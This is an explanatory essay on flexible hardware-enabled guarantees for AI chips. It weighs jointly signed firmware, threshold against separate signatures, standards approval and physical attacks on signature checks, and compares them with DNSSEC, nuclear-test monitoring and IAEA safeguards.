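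Three April 2025 reports, commissioned by the British government-funded research agency ARIA, describe flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor would see the data going into and out of the AI chip. It could issue signed statements about how the owner uses the chip and block uses that break agreed rules. The rules would be part of its firmware, and anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states" could be given the power to change them.

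*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives pseudocode for approving an update using separate signatures, without a threshold scheme. The device hashes the new firmware and goes through the accompanying signatures. It skips any signer who is not on its list or whom it has already counted, and checks each remaining signature with that signer's public key. It accepts the update once it has k valid signatures.

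Their other wishes also fit that method better. They would like post-quantum signatures, evidence of which states signed an update, and a required number of signers that can vary, with a supermajority for new firmware and a smaller majority for changing a setting within an agreed range. A chip that counts signatures can vary the requirement by changing one number, while a threshold group would need a separately split key for each level.

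Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour requiring every update to be signed by all of a small set of "approvers", which would be major states or groups of states. The manufacturer would put the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly. Each update would expire, perhaps after three months, and the chip would then lock until it received a new one. A majority of approvers might be able to extend the old rules, so that one approver could not shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

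An extension rule creates its own opportunity for cheating. Suppose seven states need five signatures for new rules and four to extend old ones. Any group of five and any group of four share at least two members, so two states that sign both could secretly keep the old rules in force. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each approver's signing device could number everything it signs and refuse to approve conflicting versions.

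Later work mostly does not specify a signature scheme. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, calls for chip controls that an international authority could update remotely. This requires all parties to trust the processor and its enclosure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that several parties approve any enforcement action. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit AI training.

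*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements. Four include kill switches, four require an authority's approval before training, and three use licences that the chip's firmware checks. The comparison has no category for joint approval of firmware. But anyone who can replace the firmware that checks a licence can remove the check, so the three licensing proposals depend on who signs the firmware.

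No government appears to have adopted joint firmware signing. ARIA's support is research funding, and the other money has been small. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts $4.1 million in FlexHEG research grants for 2024. The closest legislation is a US bill, the Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed in March 2026, according to a press release cited in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). The bill is about tracking exported chips, not who approves their firmware.

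### The argument for waiting

A government could still refuse to rely on jointly signed firmware until an official body had approved a threshold standard. Its case would have four premises:

1. States need assurance that no minority of them can push firmware onto the chips.
2. That assurance requires an evaluation of the signing protocol.
3. States will not evaluate the protocol alone, and they will not accept one another's evaluations.
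4. Only a government-approved standard can fill the gap.

If all four are true, states that want to share an ML-DSA key will probably have to wait until sometime between 2030 and 2035. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a reason to consider that delay a serious problem. Agreements of this kind are feasible partly because a few companies make all the advanced chips, and that concentration may not last.

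### Do states need protection against a minority?

Whether states need an approved threshold standard first depends on whether the chips enforce an agreement or only report on compliance. Petrie and Aarne note that voluntary updates are enough if the chips only report, because each report identifies the rules the chip was running. If a state loaded unapproved firmware, the others would see an unfamiliar version and could respond.

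Aarne and Petrie compare the two kinds of agreement with a simple model. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing is worth nothing. They assume a 10% chance that a race ends in a catastrophe, which is worth nothing to anyone. Cheating is then better than keeping the agreement only if the cheater's chance of winning is above 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or 74%.

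Where chips only report, a rival can respond as soon as it detects a violation, so the cheater's chance of winning stays closer to half. Where chips enforce the rules, a state that escapes them can get ahead while its rivals' chips are still restricted. If its chance of winning rose to 80%, cheating would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, more than keeping the agreement. The inputs are guesses, and the result changes a lot if winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5. But the model shows why a firmware key that a few states could misuse is more dangerous when chips enforce the rules.

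Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* avoids the need for a joint firmware key by having each side treat any chip made abroad as "always untrusted, even if inspected". Devices on the data centre's network cables record fingerprints of the traffic, and the inspecting side later has random samples of the work re-run and compared. The design requires guards and cameras to watch the data centre continuously.

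For chips that do enforce rules, the premise is too weak for the largest states. Aarne and Petrie expect each of these states to demand enough votes to block new rules alone. They put that number at n − k, which is two when five of seven votes are needed for approval, but blocking takes n − k + 1, or three. A great power with a single vote would have no veto, and it would worry about a hostile majority as much as a hostile minority.

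The obvious solution is to require every major power to sign the firmware. If each signs with its own key, a state is safe from firmware it didn't approve as long as it protects that key and the chip checks signatures properly, however carelessly the others handle theirs. If they share one key instead, each state also has to trust the protocol that splits the key.

A majority can also change the approval rule, since Petrie and Aarne would allow an update to change who may sign later updates. Five of seven states could sign firmware that drops the other two from the list of signers. To prevent this, the chip's designer would have to store the list and the required number of signatures in memory that no update can change.

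### Does anyone have to evaluate a signing protocol?

*Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) notes that with separate signatures, each state can use an off-the-shelf signing device, whose firmware does not support threshold signing. States would have to evaluate one new part, the code on the chip that counts signatures. This code is short but can still contain errors. Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode distinguishes signers by name rather than by key, so if the list contained the same public key under two names, the key's holder could submit one signature twice and count as two states. A reviewer can find and fix this flaw in minutes by comparing the keys, whereas finding the flaws in TALUS took specialist knowledge of lattices and signing protocols.

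A joint signing arrangement can have three useful properties: an unmodified verifier accepts its output, no single party can sign alone, and the group can change its signature algorithm without replacing the joint protocol and everyone's shares. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (Porechna, 2026) surveys existing designs and finds that each lacks at least one of these properties, but it does not prove that no design could have all three.

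Changing algorithms is hard with a threshold scheme, which matters for a chip that may run for fifteen years. If cryptographers began to doubt ML-DSA, a threshold group would need a new protocol and a new key generation ceremony. If each state signed separately, one worried state could switch to a hash-based key while the others kept theirs, provided the chip's boot code supported both algorithms and the new key was already on its list.

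The premise is sound for chips that accept only one signature in a fixed format. To share control of those chips, rival states would need either a threshold protocol, which they would have to evaluate, or a device that holds the whole key and signs when enough of them approve. They would have to trust that device and whoever houses it.

### Can states judge a protocol for themselves?

Several of the states most likely to take part (the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany) have agencies that design or vet cryptography for their own secrets. These states don't have to trust one another's evaluations or certificates, because each can study the same public specification and check the proof for itself. Outsiders found both attacks on TALUS by working from published descriptions of the scheme.

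Large states have a different problem, which is that an agency might keep a flaw secret. If one of the seven states found a way to forge the joint signature, it could free its own chips from the rules while the other states' chips stayed restricted, so it would have an incentive to endorse the protocol. This is a good reason not to rely on a rival's evaluation, but it is an equally good reason not to rely on a rival's standard.

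Smaller states have a stronger case for waiting, because many have few cryptographers who could check a threshold ML-DSA proof. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests, in its discussion of intelligence, that a third country could trust the United States to watch China, and China to watch the United States, because each has an interest in catching the other. Similarly, a small state might accept a protocol that both powers had adopted for their own shares. But each power could have found a different flaw and be hoping that the other had missed it.

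Aarne and Petrie would give smaller states influence by letting a bloc of them act as a single approver. A threshold key is a natural way for the bloc's members to share that one vote, so the states with the least expertise might be the ones that most need a threshold scheme. Alternatively, the chip could count the members' signatures too, for example by treating ten valid signatures from fifteen small states as the bloc's approval. This takes more boot code but no new cryptography.

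States could also evaluate a protocol together. Aarne and Petrie argue that a back door is much harder to hide if the designers must justify every choice to partners who distrust them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that outside experts attack the technology before states adopt it, perhaps in an international contest run by NIST.

There is a small precedent for inspecting code jointly. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which the participants inspected code together and then ran it on private data from several organisations. They were on good terms, so the demonstration is weak evidence of whether rival governments would cooperate in the same way.

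### Would only an approved standard do?

Procurement rules are the best argument for a standard. A US civilian agency may sign only with validated products, and South Korea and China have their own rules. Where the rules require an approval, a convincing proof cannot replace it. Separate signatures would largely avoid this problem, since each state could use an algorithm and device its own rules already allow, as long as the chip could verify that algorithm.

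But a NIST standard would satisfy only some of these rules. A Chinese operator would still need a Chinese certificate and a Korean agency a Korean one, and seven states might need seven approvals. The rules also have exceptions. An agreement on AI chips would probably involve defence or intelligence agencies, and the NSA could approve a threshold signer for US national security systems before NIST published a standard.

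Participating governments could also write the protocol into the agreement and appoint a joint panel to maintain it. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to start with an interim standard based on existing technology and replace it later. The UN scientific advisers' brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that an internationally accepted way of checking developers' claims would reduce geopolitical tension. An ISO/IEC standard would give more governments a vote, but ISO/IEC has so far standardised only components and, like NIST, approved Dual_EC_DRBG.

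Standards bodies provide upkeep, which a proof cannot. A group that had adopted the fourth version of TALUS would have had to find out on its own that a researcher had broken it. When a standard fails, a known body is responsible for warning users and withdrawing it, although NIST took years to do so with Dual_EC_DRBG. A joint panel could do the same job if the states gave it staff and a budget.

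States therefore need someone to evaluate and maintain a threshold protocol, but they don't necessarily need an approved standard first. A national standards body is the most practical choice for allies that already follow NIST, but a much less likely one for the United States and China together.

### What a signature standard cannot settle

If NIST approved a threshold ML-DSA scheme and seven states used it correctly, with any five able to sign, every chip would accept their signature. The states would still have to answer three questions that a signature standard does not cover, and they would face the same questions if each signed separately.

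#### Is the firmware benign?

A valid signature proves that at least five states approved a particular file. They may have approved a file with a hidden weakness, because the code is long and nobody reads every line with equal care. Each state would need to get the source code, compile it, and check that the result matched the file byte for byte. Even then, a compromised compiler could insert the same malicious code into every state's build, so the states should use compilers from different sources.

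If seven states reviewed the firmware file independently and each had an even chance of spotting a planted flaw, all of them would miss it only once in 128 times. If they all relied on one laboratory with the same chance, they would miss it half the time. A state that finds a flaw also has to tell the others. If two states refused to sign but could not explain why, perhaps to protect an intelligence source, the other five could still approve the file.

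#### Does the chip accept another key?

A manufacturer could build in a second public key and keep the matching private key. Ordinary testing would not reveal this, because testers without the private key would only see the chip accept the joint signature and reject their forgeries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the related possibility of a decoy, a properly designed root of trust that is on the chip but does not control what it runs.

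The chip's own reports are of limited help in checking its boot code. Boot code can measure the firmware it loads, but no earlier code measures the boot code, so a malicious version could report a false measurement of itself. To check the boot code, inspectors would have to destroy a chip by removing its layers one by one, then compare scans of the layers with the published design.

Inspectors can therefore check only a sample. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one device in 1,000. If somebody had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of including at least one. The chance would be 95% with 3,000 altered devices and about 10% with 100. Sampling protects much better against secret changes to a whole data centre's chips than against changes to a few.

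Aarne and Petrie describe another defence, in which rival blocs each supply a guarantee processor and the device locks unless the two processors agree. A hidden key in one bloc's processor would then be useless, because the other processor would reject the firmware. Either bloc could still sabotage the device by making its processor disagree, and both would have to trust the enclosure around the processors.

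#### Does the chip carry out the check?

Someone with physical access to a chip can attack its signature check. Petrie and Aarne describe the most common method, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage during the check. On an unprotected chip, this can let the replacement firmware pass without any of the seven states' keys.

Designers can make the chip repeat the check. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeded and each took a second, an attacker would get through in about 17 minutes on average. If the attacker had to defeat two checks independently, the average would rise to a million seconds, or about twelve days. In practice the two checks might share a weakness, so the gain could be much smaller.

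Enclosures that detect tampering are another layer of defence. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices with the highest FIPS 140 rating for physical protection, from IBM and Private Machines. Researchers have not publicly broken them, but it is unclear how well they would withstand a state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a 2020 attack in which a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security component despite its high certification. Cankaya concludes that physical monitoring will remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

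### Arrangements that rivals already use

Governments already rely on signed or authenticated data from systems they do not fully control. Three of these arrangements show which kinds of approval have been enough in practice.

| Arrangement | Cryptographic approval | When it came |
|---|---|---|
| Key ceremonies for the internet's root zone | RSA and SHA-256 in US federal standards; signing device validated under FIPS 140-2 | Before the first ceremony in June 2010 |
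| Authentication of nuclear-test-monitoring data | DSA, a signature algorithm, in a US federal standard | 1994, two years before the treaty opened for signature |
| Jointly used nuclear safeguards equipment | The inspecting bodies' own authorisation, after tests for weaknesses | Before each type of device enters routine use |

#### The internet's root zone

The root zone is the master list that tells computers where to find the operators of .com, .uk and every other top-level domain. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, holds the top key in the system of signatures that protects this list. It uses the key four times a year at a filmed ceremony in one of two secure facilities in the United States.

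Three of the seven volunteer officers assigned to a facility must take part to activate the signing device. Seven other volunteers each hold a card with part of the key that encrypts the backups, and any five of them can restore that key. This is the same five-of-seven rule, applied to recovery instead of signing. The device holds the whole signing key and produces an ordinary RSA signature. In Porechna's terms, an unmodified verifier accepts the output, but a compromised device could sign alone.

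The officers' control also depends on procedure. In April 2020, when the pandemic prevented travel, several of them sent ICANN the keys to the boxes that held their credentials, and staff carried out the ceremony while the officers watched remotely. Staff prepared nine months of signatures instead of the usual three. States that distrusted each other could hardly accept such an exception. A threshold scheme would have let the officers take part from home.

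Russia's and China's national domains are both signed under the DNSSEC root key, even though the US Commerce Department supervised ICANN's work on the root until 2016. But a country that loses confidence in that key can tell its network operators to trust a different one. A chip's owner cannot replace a key fused into the hardware, so states have reason to be more demanding about firmware.

#### Monitoring for nuclear tests

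The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for 337 monitoring stations and laboratories worldwide. The host country usually operates the station, so the other members need to know that the host has not altered the data. Stations therefore sign their data before sending it to Vienna, where the treaty organisation checks the signatures and distributes the data to all members. Each station signs with its own key, so nobody needs a threshold scheme.

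Hosts have the opposite worry, that a device on their territory might secretly send out sensitive information. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, worked on this problem for arms-control sensors and found that signatures can carry hidden messages. In 1993 he showed that DSA makes this particularly easy. Members still used DSA, which suggests that states can accept a known weakness in an approved algorithm if they can limit what data the device can access and send.

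Russia, China and the United States all host stations, although the treaty has never entered into force. When Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, it said its stations would keep sending data. The arrangement is good evidence that rivals will trust a foreign government's standard for ordinary signatures. It also shows that approval can end, since NIST stopped approving DSA for new signatures in 2023.

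#### Shared safeguards equipment

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Euratom, the European nuclear authority, monitor civil nuclear sites in the European Union. Under a partnership agreed in 1992, they share cameras, seals and other equipment. Each body must still be able to reach its own conclusions, so the devices authenticate their data in a way that each body can check.

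The IAEA authorises each type of device before inspectors use it routinely. As part of this process, outside specialists look for ways to defeat the device. The IAEA depends on member states for much of the development and testing, but no single state's certificate decides whether it uses a device. Of the three cases, this is closest to the joint evaluation that a group of states could organise for a threshold protocol.

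The comparison has limits, because the IAEA and Euratom are partners, and inspectors who suspect a faulty camera can replace it and recount the nuclear material. If states discovered a flaw in a joint firmware protocol, someone might already have used it to install firmware on thousands of chips, or to recover a key that those chips would still accept.
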